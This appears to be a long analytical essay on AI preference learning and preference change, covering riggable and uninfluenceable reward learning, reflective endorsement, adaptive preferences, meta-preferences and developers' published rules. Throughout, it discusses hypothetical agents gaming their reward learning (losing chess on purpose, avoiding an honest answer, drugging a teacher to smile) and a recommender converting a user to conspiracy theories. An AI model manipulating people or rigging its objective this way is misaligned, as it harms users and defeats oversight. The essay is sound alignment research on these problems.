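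In the first version, two levers set the robot's job, and the robot can reach both. Its best plan is to cook the pizzas, then walk to the lever marked "cooking" and stop. This takes four moves and earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The walk to the lever only serves to make the cooking count. If the robot stopped after cooking, it would score 0.95 as a cook instead of 0.8, and −0.05 as a washer instead of −0.2. So the plan it picks is worse than stopping after cooking, whichever job is the right one.

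Armstrong calls a learning process like this *riggable*. It is *unriggable* if the robot can't change what it should expect to learn. In symbols, if h is a complete history of what the robot did and saw, the average reward function

Σₕ P(h | π) · E[R | h]

must be the same for every policy π. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses a plan that is certain to be worse by all the reward functions it might learn. Every riggable process, on the other hand, leads to such plans if one relabels the reward functions in a suitable way.

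A rule can sound like learning and still be riggable. *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's summary of that work, describes an AI that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. It can ask two guards, one honest and one a liar, and must accept the honest guard's answer once it is 99% sure which guard that is. If it is 98% sure, expects the honest guard to say "cake", and would find death easier to provide, its best move is to stop investigating before it reaches 99%.

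The next version of the robot's house has no levers, and the robot can go to the owner's room and ask whether to cook or wash. Before asking, the robot considers the two answers equally likely, and the process is unriggable because nothing the robot does can change those odds.

But the robot may still be able to choose whom to learn from. Armstrong adds an infant who answers at random, and the robot adopts the first answer it gets from either the infant or an adult. The robot expects each answer with equal probability whomever it asks, so the process remains unriggable. It therefore has no reason to prefer the adult and will ask whoever is nearer. Armstrong and colleagues got this result in their simulated family, where the father stood one square away and the mother two. When the parents' answers were independent, the agent asked the father and expected to earn 5.2 points. It earned only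 2.45 when scored by the mother's answers, which the researchers had defined as correct, and could have earned 5.0 by asking her.

The paper's chess example shows a more serious problem with unriggable processes. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so this process is also unriggable. Yet the agent reverses the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

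Ruling out such cases takes a stronger condition, *uninfluenceable* learning. What the agent learns must depend only on facts about the world that its actions can't alter. If μ is one way the world might be, the condition is

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

In an uninfluenceable learning process, the world the agent is in determines the right reward function, and the history helps the agent work out which world that is. "Do what the adult wants" meets this condition if the adult already has a view. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

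Armstrong warns that meeting the condition doesn't make a process good. A robot meets the condition if it never learns anything, always follows the infant, or finds out what the adult wants and does the opposite.

The condition also doesn't protect the person who gives the feedback. A commenter on Armstrong's summary describes an agent that is certain from the start that it should maximize how much its teacher smiles. Nothing can change that goal, so the learning process is uninfluenceable, but the agent has a strong reason to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. The commenter suggests adding a constraint that treats the teacher's mind separately from the rest of the world, much as path-specific objectives do.

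When people are still forming a preference, there may be no fact about it for the AI to learn. The discussion under Armstrong's post lists three things that happen when an AI asks someone what they want: the AI learns about the person, the person learns about themselves, and the person forms new preferences. The third is unavoidable, because people's preferences are incomplete and often contradict each other, but it also gives the AI an opportunity to manipulate them. If Alice has never considered how many good dinners she would trade for a year of life, asking her will partly create the answer, and the way the AI asks may affect what she decides.

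Armstrong accepts that learning from human feedback is generally riggable. He suggests tolerating a little rigging in return for other benefits, while trying to measure and limit it. But if Alice's answer doesn't exist until someone asks, measuring the rigging requires some idea of what she would have said if the assistant had asked her well.

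## Can it be scored by what the person would endorse on reflection?

To know what Alice would have said if the assistant had asked her well, someone has to decide what asking well involves. A natural suggestion is to give her the facts and time to think, then act on whatever she approves of. This approval is called reflective endorsement. An AI could wait and ask the real Alice later, but by then it may have shaped her answer. It could avoid that influence by working out what an idealized Alice would say, but nobody can ask her.

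### What would a better-informed self want?

Firth introduced the ideal judge mentioned earlier to explain what makes an act right: an act is right if this "ideal observer" would approve of it. The observer knows every non-moral fact, pictures all of them vividly, is consistent, and has no personal stake or emotional involvement. Such an observer would be good at settling a quarrel, but is a poor guide to whether Alice should have the burger.

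In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed a test that leaves the person as she is and changes only what she has in mind. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which someone repeatedly and vividly confronts the desire with all the relevant information. Alice would repeatedly picture the meal, the next morning and the next ten years, and any craving that remained would be rational. Allan Gibbard objected in 1990 that vividness can also corrupt people, since an honest official who dwelt on everything a bribe could buy might end up taking it.

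In 1986, Peter Railton treated the informed self as an adviser. His example is Lonnie, a dehydrated traveller who feels ill and craves milk, which would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. The informed Lonnie needn't want them for himself, since his situation is different. Similarly, an informed Alice has no use for a reminder about vegetables, but she might want the ordinary Alice to get one.

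In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this kind of idealization to AI and called it *coherent extrapolated volition*. He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box B serves him better than doing what he said.

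Most cases are harder than Fred's, and Yudkowsky named three ways an extrapolation can go wrong. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is, *muddle* is how far it contradicts itself, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. Fred's case has almost none of these, because one sentence would persuade him. Yudkowsky intended the proposal to apply to humanity as a whole, and only where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

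To write this as a score, let F be whatever process of learning and reflection the designers choose, and let θ* = F(θ) be the state of mind a person reaches through it. The score is

Σₜ R_θ*(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), with t running from 0 to H − 1.

The designers still have to choose which θ goes into F. The choice makes no difference if natural Bob and influenced Bob would both arrive at the same θ*. They seem likely to do so if influenced Bob wants conspiracy content only because he believes it. He would stop wanting it once he had seen the evidence. If he also came to share natural Bob's numbers, he would score ten steps of influence at −1,000.

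But suppose Bob wants the content because he has made friends among conspiracy theorists, and he would still want it after learning that the theories are false. Reflection then doesn't change his preferences, and influenced Bob disagrees with natural Bob even when both are informed. If the designers start the reflection from Bob's original state of mind, they side with natural Bob. If they start it from his latest state of mind, the AI can raise its score by choosing whether to influence him before he reflects. Reflection removes disagreements that come from mistakes, but people who care about different things may still disagree when they are fully informed.

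### Better off, as judged by themselves

Governments also try to influence people for their own good. In 2008, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended "nudges", which steer people's choices without forbidding any option or making it much more costly. They required a nudge to make people better off "as judged by themselves", so that officials would not impose their own idea of a good life.

In 2019, L. A. Paul and Sunstein pointed out that this test can fail when the nudge changes the people who do the judging. For example, tired Diana judges that she would be worse off if the AI trainer got her off the couch, but once it does, energized Diana judges herself better off. Both judgments are Diana's own, so the test gives two answers.

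Sunstein accepted in 2018 that the standard may not pick out a single best intervention in such cases, but he argued that it still limits the options. This is a fair defence, since a trainer that left Diana injured would presumably fail by the judgment of either version of Diana. For Bob, though, both "always influence" and "never influence" pass the standard, because each produces a Bob who is glad of it.

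### Later dissatisfaction as a limit

Kanwal and Tran turn later judgment into a constraint on the AI. In their framework, the AI estimates a person's well-being over a whole course of events, τ, and tries to raise it within several limits. One limit is that the person must not end up too dissatisfied with what happened:

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T) < ε_refl.

Here θ_T is the person's state of mind at the final time T, and ε_refl is how much dissatisfaction the designers tolerate. D_refl is high if the person, looking back from θ_T, would have preferred some readily available change to what happened. The purpose is to stop the AI from giving people what they want in the moment if they will regret it, and to let it do things that are unwelcome now but they will later be glad of.

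Kanwal and Tran leave the exact measure of dissatisfaction open. A simple version for Bob is to take the best plan by his final numbers and subtract the score that those numbers give to what actually happened. Call the difference his regret. If Bob starts out natural, four ten-step plans produce these results:

| Plan | Bob at the end | His score for the plan | His best possible score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
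| Do nothing | Natural | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Always influence | Influenced | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Influence five times, then stop | Natural | −450 | 100 | 550 |
| Do nothing for seven steps, then influence | Influenced | −400 | 1,000 | 1,400 |

The constraint permits the two opposite plans and gives no reason to prefer either, so the AI chooses between them by estimated well-being. If it estimates well-being from how Bob rates each step at the time, steady influence scores 800 and leaving him alone scores 100. The AI therefore turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he approves of the change.

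The constraint can even discourage the AI from letting Bob recover. Suppose the AI has already shown him conspiracy content for five steps, and the designers tolerate a regret of up to 150 points. If it stops now, natural Bob will return and regret those five steps by 550 points. The AI can stay within the limit only by continuing to the end, so that natural Bob never returns and influenced Bob regrets nothing.

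The constraint works better when people dislike what they have become. Derek hates being a poet, so he would presumably wish his assistant had never pushed him into it. The disillusioned reader would wish for fewer clickbait articles. A limit on regret protects both of them, but it doesn't protect people from changes they come to like.

The constraint also helps to close a gap in the influence budget, which allowed an AI to leave Bob alone for seven steps and then influence him for the last three. The constraint rules out this plan because influenced Bob regrets it by 1,400 points, though for the strange reason that he wishes the AI had converted him sooner. This protection depends on what counts as a "readily available" change. The budget doesn't allow the AI to influence Bob for all ten steps, so if the designers compare the plan only with others that the budget allows, influencing him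 for three steps is the best plan by his final numbers, and his regret falls to zero.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their constraint depends on the horizon, and suggest that designers could instead require endorsement over a period of time, or add up regret while giving less weight to later regret. Using a period would make a difference only if it included natural Bob, before his conversion. His earlier and later selves would then both have to approve, which is a separate proposal with its own drawbacks.

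Their constraint on *inner coherence* has a related weakness. It limits how much a person's layers of preference conflict:

J_coh(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh,

where D_coh is high when, for instance, someone's urges and commitments recommend incompatible actions, sₜ here includes the person's beliefs as well as the state of the world, and γ can give less weight to distant conflict. On the evening when Alice craves fast food, her craving conflicts with her commitment to her health. The assistant can reduce the conflict by helping her keep the commitment, or by persuading her that it was never worth keeping. Kanwal and Tran clearly prefer the former, since they want systems to bring people's choices into line with their broader commitments and values. But the formula measures only how much conflict there is, so an Alice who has happily abandoned her commitment satisfies it perfectly.

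Another of their constraints would protect Bob more directly, because it forbids the AI from making someone's factual beliefs less accurate if those beliefs influence what they want. It wouldn't cover a change in what someone cares about if the change involved no factual error.

A developer who relied on later approval would also have to decide how long to wait. In the Hong Kong study of moral persuasion, participants' ratings were still shifted after two weeks. If the researchers had asked then whether the chatbot had improved their judgment, participants would have used the shifted judgment to answer.

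### Objections to the ideal adviser

An idealized self avoids this circularity because the AI's actions can't change it, as long as the starting point is fixed. But the same feature makes its verdicts impossible to check. If an assistant predicts what Alice will say next month about tonight's dinner, its developers can ask her then, but no one can check a prediction about an omniscient Alice. Even checkable predictions are difficult. Shen and colleagues found that language models did little better than assuming that a conversation would leave people's opinions unchanged.

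David Sobel and Connie Rosati developed the best-known objections to *full-information theories* in the mid-1990s. These theories hold that what is good for someone is what they would want if they knew everything relevant.

Sobel argued that an adviser who knows everything relevant to comparing two lives must know what each is like from the inside. But for someone who has only ever lived in a traditional religious community, not knowing any other life is part of the experience. An adviser who has also lived as a banker and a musician can't experience that life in the same way. A defender can imagine an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that this helps, because the adviser would still have to compare the lives from a point of view, and each life would supply a different one.

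The adviser's conclusions may also depend on the order in which it learns things. In Dean and Morgenstern's model of changing tastes, described earlier, suppose someone's preference points to 0 degrees, and they hear two moving accounts of how to live, one pointing 30 degrees to the left and the other 30 degrees to the right. Each account pulls the preference towards itself, with an effect strength of 1. After hearing both once, the person ends up about 4 degrees towards whichever account came last. Repetition, which Brandt's method requires, makes this worse. If the accounts keep alternating, the person eventually swings about 8 degrees to either side, and the result depends on when the reflection stops. Unlike the model, real people can notice that they are favouring the latest thing they heard. But there is no obvious rule for the order in which an ideal adviser should learn everything.

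Yudkowsky's notion of spread suggests a reply. If reflecting in different orders leads to different conclusions, the AI can treat the person's reflective preference as undetermined and act only on conclusions that hold in every order. This makes the method more trustworthy but leaves the AI without guidance on many of the questions that reflection was meant to settle.

Rosati's main objection is that the adviser's wishes may lack authority for the person. Taking in every life a person might lead would require abilities and a temperament that the person may not have, and the experience would change their character. The adviser might then have so little in common with the person that its wishes no longer seem to be the person's own. In Sobel's extreme version of this worry, a fully informed self might look at ordinary human life as we look at life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that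 its ordinary self would be better off dead.

Railton distinguishes what advisers want for themselves from what they want for the person they advise, and this answers some of the problem. An informed Alice who has lost all interest in food can still want ordinary Alice to enjoy her dinner. But the distinction doesn't help if the adviser pities everyone less informed. Designers could stipulate that the adviser must care about the person's good, but the theory was supposed to explain what a person's good is.

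In 1996, Rosati suggested fixing this by counting the adviser's wishes only if the person, thinking clearly under ordinary conditions, would accept that the conditions of idealization give the adviser authority. Alice would probably accept advice from a version of herself who had slept well and read her latest test results, but she might refuse it from one who had lived ten thousand lives. Modest idealizations like the first are also easier to predict, and they may be all she needs for a decision about dinner. However, the test now depends on what the actual Alice accepts, so an assistant that can influence which conditions she accepts can influence which adviser she gets. To get her to order fast food, for example, it could persuade her that people think most clearly when they are relaxed and hungry.

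### When serving ideal preferences spoils the real ones

Even if all these problems were solved and the AI knew exactly what a person would want on reflection, the AI might still turn them into someone who doesn't want it.

This could happen to the man in Carroll and colleagues' example who always drinks one unit of water less than he aims for. Suppose his original target of two units is also what he would aim for after perfect reflection, so his actual preferences already match his ideal ones. If the AI makes him anxious enough to aim for three, he drinks two, which is exactly what he would ideally want. But his actual preferences no longer match his ideal ones, because he now wants more water than he would want on reflection, and he worries about it.

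This can happen because the score uses θ* to rate the AI's actions and their consequences, but doesn't measure how close the person's actual state of mind, θₜ, is to θ*. If moving θₜ away from θ* helps produce outcomes that rate well by θ*, the highest-scoring policy will do so. The initial-preference score has the same flaw, and idealizing the preferences doesn't remove it.

On reflection the man would hate being made anxious, but the basic model can't include this in his ideal preferences, because its reward functions score outcomes in the world and not changes in someone's mind. Designers could extend the model so that the ideal self judges the person's whole history, including how their mind changed. That would solve the man's problem, but the ideal self would then need a view about which ways of changing a mind are acceptable, and the designers would need to know it.

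They could instead subtract a penalty for the distance between θₜ and θ*:

Σₜ [ R_θ*(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) − c · d(θₜ, θ*) ],

where c sets the size of the penalty. The AI would no longer gain from making the man anxious, as long as c was high enough. But it would gain from turning everyone into their ideal selves, whether or not they had asked. If reflection would lead Alice to give up fast food, the assistant would have a reason to work on her until she gave it up. She might well approve of the destination and still resent being taken there.

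### Constructing preferences instead of discovering them

In 2019, Stuart Armstrong proposed constructing a person's preferences, on the assumption that nobody has a complete set for an AI to discover. He would build them from *partial preferences*, the comparisons people make in their heads between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or being poor. Each is weighted by how strongly the person feels about it. Armstrong had earlier shown that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants, and he avoids that problem here by looking for these comparisons in people's thoughts. He accepts that treating them as the person's preferences is a normative choice.

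People have few such comparisons in mind at any moment, so the AI has to draw out more by asking hypothetical questions. Armstrong allows only brief questions that don't put people into an unusual state of mind, because a long scenario could create a preference that wasn't there before. The AI then constructs a single utility function, a rule that gives a number to every possible outcome, in four main steps:

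1. It groups similar partial preferences together.
2. It extends each group to situations that the person has never considered.
3. It adds the results together according to their weights, so that a compromise emerges where they conflict.
4. It adjusts the weights to reflect meta-preferences, such as a wish to be more generous.

Reflection removes or changes preferences that depend on factual errors. Suppose someone wants to date a particular person because they think the relationship would make them happy and respected. The AI records a preference for being happy and respected, and steers them away from the relationship if it would have the opposite effect.

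This corrects people's mistakes without idealizing their characters. Armstrong says the result would be selfish or bigoted if the person is. It also reflects the person's preferences at one moment, or averaged over a short period. A shorter period gives more weight to passing urges, and a longer one leaves more room for drift and manipulation. Because it is tied to a particular time, this method is close to the initial-preference score with factual errors removed, and it carries the same risk of lock-in. Armstrong expected human preferences to become stable before long anyway, and recognized that it would be hard to leave room for real moral growth.

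Some of the steps are far from practical. One critic said he valued conscious experience but had no idea how to extend that preference to every physical system that might be conscious. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning couldn't yet do this.

Another commenter asked what it would mean for the finished construction to be correct. People are collections of atoms that don't behave like ideal agents, so in his view preferences exist only within some model of a person. Once designers have chosen the model and the procedure for extracting preferences from it, the AI has no further "actual preferences" to check its answer against. Designers can only try to model people as people want to be modelled. Armstrong said, more mildly, that human preferences are inconsistent, so the AI should look for a good approximation that covers the contradictions.

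If the commenter is right, there is no fact about what Alice really wants for dinner in the way there is a fact about her blood type. That doesn't make every construction of her preferences equally good. Armstrong argued that even a rough construction would exclude disasters. For example, an AI that ended all human contact because contact is sometimes painful would violate preferences that almost everyone obviously has. Alice's preference about dinner is less obvious. One sensible procedure might give her commitment slightly more weight than her craving, another slightly less, and the two would lead to different meals. If she has no actual preference to compare the results with, the procedures' designers or Alice must choose between them.

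One could show Alice the result and ask whether she recognizes herself in it. Armstrong expected many people to reject the result simply because a machine had told them what they really prefer, and he suggested involving people in constructing it. He also wondered whether an AI might subtly manipulate people into accepting the result, if its designers were confident that it was safe. Acceptance would then be useless as a check, because people would approve of the result for the same reason that Bob, once influenced, approves of conspiracy videos. A commenter added that people who discovered the manipulation might rebel even more. By 2022, Armstrong had coauthored with Franklin the paper that called for research on preference change, and Kanwal and Tran took the concept of meta-preferences from that paper.

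### What the developers' rules say

Chatbot developers now refer to reflection in their public rules. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), asks models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully, as well as what the user seems to want immediately. For instance, before sending an angry email for a user, the model can mention that the user might regret it. OpenAI also warns against "a model that privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may help a user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would conclude as a decision the user has already made.

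This rule uses the user's current preferences, after they have had a chance to reflect. The model consults the idealized self only to choose what to bring up, and the real person still decides. This avoids most of Sobel's and Rosati's objections, because the person doesn't have to follow the idealized self's advice. It also limits the damage from bad predictions, which lead to unnecessary questions rather than wrong actions. The rule does less to protect people whose preferences the model has already changed. Influenced Bob, for example, could reflect for an hour and still ask for more conspiracy videos.

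Mowshowitz complains that several considerations already settle many of the document's new examples, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This criticism seems to apply to the angry email, because almost everyone agrees that waiting is wise. Alice's case is harder, because her first request may have been the reflective one and her second a craving, or she may have made the first in a panic and since thought better of it.

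The Model Spec also tells models to facilitate human agency, which Newsroom America summarizes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This doesn't imply that a person's preferences at any particular time should take priority, because it protects people's ability to form and act on preferences, whatever those turn out to be.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to describe the character and conduct the company wants from its models, gives the idealized self a larger role. It says that acceptable forms of reliance on Claude are "those that a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, so Claude can simply provide it, unless they have said they want to improve their skills. The time index here is reflective endorsement, because the standard is what the person would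 approve of if they thought about it, whether or not they have. Claude therefore has to predict what the person would endorse, although the constitution also tells it to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives.

Another passage, on manipulation, treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it expects would upset them if they found out. This test depends on how the person as they are now would react to one extra fact. That is a much smaller idealization than Firth's or Yudkowsky's, and Claude can check the reaction by telling them. Natural Bob would be upset to learn that an AI was trying to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, but influenced Bob might thank it, so the test protects him only if the AI applies it before he changes.

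Neither document settles what Alice's assistant should do, but both would let it remind her of her earlier request and ask whether she still wants the fast food. It would have to word the reminder carefully, because "You asked me to stop you from doing this" and "You were worried about your health back then" are both true but could lead her to choose differently.

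## What makes a change of preference legitimate?

Suppose Alice orders a salad after one reminder but would have ordered a burger after the other. She would probably approve of her dinner either way, so her approval can't show which reminder was fair. To judge that, we have to consider how the assistant changed her mind as well as which version of her preferences should count.

The cases of Bob and Diana have identical rewards and transitions, yet many people object only to what the AI does to Bob.

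Carroll and colleagues use this pair to argue that the mathematical structure of a normatively ambiguous case may not be enough to identify the right behavior, even if exactly one behavior is right. Suppose an AI starts at random in either Bob's situation or Diana's, and suppose it should side with natural Bob and with energized Diana. Any general scoring rule treats the two alike, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

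Carroll and colleagues doubt that it is practical for designers to add the facts that the model leaves out, such as whether the AI deceived anyone. A social media feed, for example, can influence its users' hobbies, travel plans and politics, and different facts may matter for each. They also think the numbers could still coincide even if they described each self's wishes perfectly, especially if different selves' scores have no common scale.

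If designers can't collect every relevant fact, it matters all the more to know which ones to look for.

### The same taste, acquired in different ways

People may react differently to Bob and Diana just because they approve of exercise and disapprove of conspiracy theories. The AI researcher Nora Ammann rules out that explanation by comparing two people who end up with the same taste. One man finds jazz boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he listens to it and goes to concerts for weeks until he loves it. A woman comes to love jazz because she joined a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. Most people would find something wrong with how the woman's taste changed, but not with how the man's did.

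Ammann calls the man's change of values legitimate and the woman's illegitimate. The term comes from political philosophy, where a government's legitimacy can depend on how it came to power, whatever one thinks of its policies. Ammann tentatively judges a change by how far the person directed it and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones, so value lock-in is also a failure.

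By this test, Diana's change is legitimate if she signed up for the trainer, knew what the nudges were for and could turn them off. It is much less clearly legitimate if the trainer came with her phone and started nudging her unasked, even if the rewards were the same.

Bob did not set out to become a conspiracy theorist, which counts against his change. The change is easy to reverse, though, because in the model he recovers one step after the AI stops. But influenced Bob will never ask it to stop. Being able to leave protects people only if they would still want to leave once they have started to change. The AI could stop for a day and ask Bob the next morning, when he would be natural Bob again, whether to resume. That wouldn't work for anyone whose change outlasts the break.

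Ammann also considers someone who comes to love jazz because a recommender keeps showing them videos about it. They never sought the change, and the company profits from their attention, but nobody coerced them. She finds this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Much of AI systems' influence on people is of this kind, so her test gives developers no clear answer in many of the cases they most need to judge.

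Ammann's test can also rule out changes for the better. If someone could press a button that made everyone in the world oppose war, pressing it would fail the test, because nobody would have directed their own change. Ammann accepts this because she thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes.

### Wants that shrink to fit

Some preferences change without anyone trying to change them. Suppose that Grace subscribes to an AI tutor hoping to discuss novels, but it can only give quizzes about the plot. At first she would score a good discussion at 10 and a quiz at 4. After six months of quizzes, she has lost interest in discussions and scores them at 2 and quizzes at 8. Her score for what the service provides has doubled, although the service has not improved.

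*Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983) introduced what became the standard term for wants like these, *adaptive preferences*, meaning preferences that have adjusted to what is available. In the fable behind the title, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. He stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his lack of interest is a poor reason for keeping them from him. Yet if all that matters is satisfying wants, he loses nothing when someone does so.

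Elster objected to only some adjustments of this kind. A Stoic who decides to want only what he can get is deliberately shaping his own character, whereas the fox is subject to a blind mechanism that works "behind his back". Richard Holton's preface to the 2016 edition describes two problems this mechanism creates for anyone who aims to satisfy people's wants. First, the fox would have been better off with the grapes. Second, if people could adapt to anything, every course of action would end up satisfying them, so the aim would give no guidance. An AI scored by final preferences comes close to that situation whenever people's preferences are easy to change.

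Grace's change fails Elster's test because her wants shrank, without her noticing, to fit what the tutor could do. Diana's passes because the trainer gave her something extra to want. When she is tired, her dislike of exercise may be the adaptive preference, if she has decided that workouts are pointless because she lacks the energy for them. The test doesn't fit Bob's case well, because nothing he wanted was out of reach. Elster's account explains why contentment with a limited service proves little, but not what is wrong with drawing someone into a new enthusiasm.

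Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argued that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. His test is whether the person would endorse the preference if they examined it, and how they acquired it matters less. The ordinary person makes this judgment, rather than the ideal advisers of the previous section.

*Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (Breakey, 2010) defends this view with the example of Amy, whose parents forced her into relentless tennis practice as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. As an adult, Amy loves tennis, and taking it away would be a real loss to her. This is a good argument against ignoring a preference because of its origins, but it doesn't excuse her parents. An AI may likewise have to respect a preference that it should never have caused. Grace's tutor should now give her good quizzes,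 but its developers shouldn't count her higher ratings as a success.

Breakey also argues that a person's adapted preferences are good reasons for deciding what happens to *her*, but poor reasons for deciding which opportunities other people should have. It made sense for Grace to stop wanting discussions she couldn't get. But that gives the company no reason to think its next subscriber would be better off without them, even if a thousand users like Grace say they don't miss the discussions.

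### Reasons and other causes

Grace's wants changed through repeated disappointment, without anyone giving her a reason to change them. A common view is that influence is acceptable if it gives people reasons and lets them judge, as when someone accurately explains how a vaccine works. Influence that bypasses their judgment, such as slipping a drug into their coffee, is unacceptable on this view.

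But a simple version of this test, which lets an AI change people only by argument, gives the wrong results for Bob and Diana. It would allow the AI to convert Bob, because conspiracy videos consist largely of arguments and supposed evidence, so he can say that he listened to reasons and made up his own mind. It would also stop the AI from getting Diana to exercise, because exercise changed her outlook by energizing her, without any argument.

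Two refinements to the test help. The first is to consider why the AI chose its arguments. Bob's AI showed him the videos because he gives higher scores once converted, and it would have done so whether they were true or false. An AI that chose what to show him for its accuracy would have influenced him differently, even if he had changed his mind just as much. The second is to apply the test to Diana's decision to start exercising. The trainer can truthfully tell her that she usually feels better after a workout, and she can weigh that before she decides. If she then starts, she has agreed to the effect on her mood.

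A stricter rule would forbid hidden influence. Ben Colburn claimed that preferences formed through hidden influences are defective. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replied that Colburn's argument does not show that anything is wrong with them. After all, someone can learn the real cause of their taste for ice cream and go on liking it. But Bruckner said he would revise his own test to require that people reflect on how a preference formed as well as on the preference itself.

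This revision makes his test more demanding for AI systems. Besides saying that she likes quizzes, Grace would need to know that she lost interest in discussions because the tutor couldn't hold one. She might then decide to join a book club. Bob would need to know that the AI picked his videos to make him easier to please. Knowing this might make him doubt his new preferences, or he might still thank the AI for opening his eyes, whatever its motive.

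### Preferences about one's own preferences

Another way to avoid relying on influenced Bob is to ask natural Bob whether he wants to change. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that the only way to separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones is to learn what people want their preferences to be. They object to methods that penalize departures from a baseline or cut the causal path through the person, because some users like how a recommender changes them, and knowing what caused a shift doesn't reveal whether the person minds it.

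They distinguish several kinds of meta-preference. Someone can like a film and wish they didn't, which makes it a guilty pleasure, or dislike exercise and dislike that about themselves. People also have wishes about their future preferences. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on the cuisine. Someone can also have a guilty pleasure without wanting to lose it. People care about how their preferences change, too. Diana might want to enjoy exercise but not want an app to nag her into it.

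Meta-preferences can distinguish cases that have identical reward tables. Natural Bob presumably doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist, while tired Diana may well want to become someone who works out. If she doesn't, the trainer should leave her alone, even if other people think exercise would do her good. If asked in advance, Grace would probably have objected to losing interest in discussing novels.

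Carroll and colleagues suggest that reward functions could express such wishes directly if each self could also score changes from one state of mind to another. But under the current-preference score, natural Bob's objection would count only once, so the rewards accumulated over a long enough horizon would still outweigh it, however strong it was. His objection would have to work as a veto to protect him at every horizon.

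A rule that lets people veto changes to their preferences must also specify when they are asked, because Bob is glad that he likes conspiracy content once he has been influenced to like it. Ashton and Franklin propose asking for consent before the change. If a recommender could predict how an item would affect someone's preferences, it could ask whether they were comfortable with that before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which warns people about a film's content before they watch it. A recommender could also tell users what it has inferred about them. Someone identified as a fan of 1970s musicals could reply that this was a passing phase.

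Consent of this kind depends on an accurate forecast, and Shen and colleagues' results suggest that such forecasts are still poor. Real conversions also tend to be gradual. If it takes 300 videos to turn someone into a conspiracy theorist, no single video deserves a warning. It would make more sense to ask people now and then about the direction their views are taking.

Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But they admit that a recommender could change the meta-preferences first and then change the preferences with the user's permission. For example, it could persuade a user that open-minded people want to have their beliefs shaken before asking for consent to change their preferences. How easy this would be is an open question.

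This argument shows that an AI needs to know people's meta-preferences, but it doesn't show that knowing them is enough. Bob might want to become a conspiracy theorist to fit in with his friends. He would then have consented to the change, and anyone who still objected would need another reason, such as that the theories are false or that he might harm other people.

### Norms for the AI's role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that these preferences change over time and across contexts. They conclude that preferences can't be the target for AI systems with many uses. They propose that an AI should instead meet normative standards that suit its social role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. A system with a narrow job would follow criteria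 specific to that job, and a general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant.

This approach handles Bob, Diana and Grace well. A personal trainer's job includes encouraging clients who don't feel like exercising, but a news feed's role doesn't permit it to convert its readers to conspiracy theories. A good tutor who can't discuss novels tells the student so and suggests someone who can. We can make these judgments without comparing the scores of different selves, and they explain people's reactions to Bob and Diana rather well. An AI also can't lower the standard for its own conduct by changing one user, because the feed's role stays the same however much Bob comes to enjoy the videos.

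However, much of the original problem returns for a general-purpose assistant. A good assistant presumably respects Alice's choices and also helps her keep to her plans. These norms conflict on the evening when she wants fast food. A norm of following her considered wishes wouldn't resolve the conflict, because we would still have to work out which wishes those are.

The outcome of the negotiation also depends on when it takes place, because people's views about how an AI should behave can be influenced. In Shi and colleagues' trial, a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT made participants more willing to confide in an AI. If that happened across a whole society, future negotiators might permit forms of dependence that today's negotiators would reject. Moving the problem to public norms still has advantages, because norms usually change more slowly than one person's tastes, and many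 people can see the change and argue about it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a research agenda and don't claim a decisive argument for each part.

### What an AI would have to observe

Every one of these tests requires information that clicks and ratings don't provide.

| Test | What the AI would have to find out | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | What the person used to want and couldn't get | Someone who has given up behaves like someone who has lost interest |
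| Endorsement | What they think of the preference once they know how it formed | The AI has to know its own part in forming it |
| Self-direction | Who started the change, and whether the person could have stopped it | People who have changed may no longer want to stop |
| Reasons | What persuaded them, and whether it was true | People often don't know what persuaded them |
| Meta-preferences | What they wanted to become, before they changed | Someone has to foresee the change in order to ask |
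| Role norms | What people have agreed that such a system should do | The agreement may not cover hard cases |

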